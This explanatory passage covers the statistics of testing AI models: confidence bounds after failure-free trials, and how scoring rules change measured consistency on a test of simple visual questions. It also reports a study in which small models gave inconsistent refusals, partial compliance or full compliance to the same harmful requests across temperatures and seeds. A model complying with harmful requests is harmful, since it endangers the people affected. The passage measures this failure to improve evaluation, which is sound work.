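If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial must test for the type of failure being measured. If 30 questions in a 300-question test concern gas leaks, safe answers to all 30 lower the limit for gas leaks only to about 10%.

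One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. A builder should plan for one failure, because even a fairly safe model can produce one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Repeating questions does not lower the limit for new ones. If a chatbot answers 100 questions 30 times each without a failure, its average failure rate on those 100 is probably below 0.1%, but the limit on its failure rate for new questions is still 3%.

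Asking a question repeatedly can show whether it ever produces a failure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (starting values for the random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mix of refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, or at least two of these. Some of this variation came from the LLM judge.

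Larsen also checked how often the verdict from one Llama 3.1 8B response matched the verdict based on many. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1, where using three responses raised agreement to about 95%. A single response to each request can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it is weak evidence that any particular request is safe.

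### The same questions can measure different things

The scoring rule can matter as much as the number of questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four small variations on one task. The table shows how the five most consistent models did under three rules.

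| What counts as success | Scores of the top five models |
|---|---|
| One attempt at one question is correct | 96% to 98% |
| At least one of 16 attempts in a group is correct | 100% |
| All 16 attempts in a group are correct | 80% to 92%, average 86% |

The 16 attempts consist of four attempts at each of the group's four questions. Kelly and colleagues estimated the last score from the six answers they had collected for each question. If five of the six are correct, four answers drawn at random from them have a 1/3 chance of all being correct. The group's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

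Some of the drop from single-attempt accuracy is arithmetic. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of succeeding, all 16 would succeed only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors tended to fall on the same questions. The consistency score depends on how a model's errors are distributed across questions as well as how many it makes.

The scoring rule also determines which improvements a test can detect. When Gemini 4 Carbon did more reasoning before answering, its single-attempt score rose from 90.9% to 95.6%, and its consistency score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its score for getting at least one attempt right stayed at 100%. A developer who used only this last score would have seen no benefit from the extra reasoning, and adding more questions of the same kind would hardly have helped.

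Measuring consistency takes more questions. For the top five models, the margin was about 1.6 points for single attempts and 4 to 6 points for consistency, because there are only 136 groups and one slip can greatly change a group's score. Narrowing the consistency margin to 3 points would take roughly 460 groups, or more than 1,800 questions. Scores for parts of the test are even less precise. The reasoning and language category has only 18 groups, so the best model's consistency score of 88.9% has an interval from 72% to 100%.

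A much smaller set is enough for a rough ranking. The 112 questions that Kelly and colleagues released rank models almost as the full set does, with a correlation of 0.97, though the models' consistency scores range widely, from 19% to 92%.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Ordinary tests still require choosing a scoring rule. If each tenant asks the housing association's chatbot one question, single-attempt accuracy estimates what share of tenants will get a correct answer. If the chatbot drafts legal notices in batches and one wrong date means redoing the whole batch, the consistency score is more relevant.
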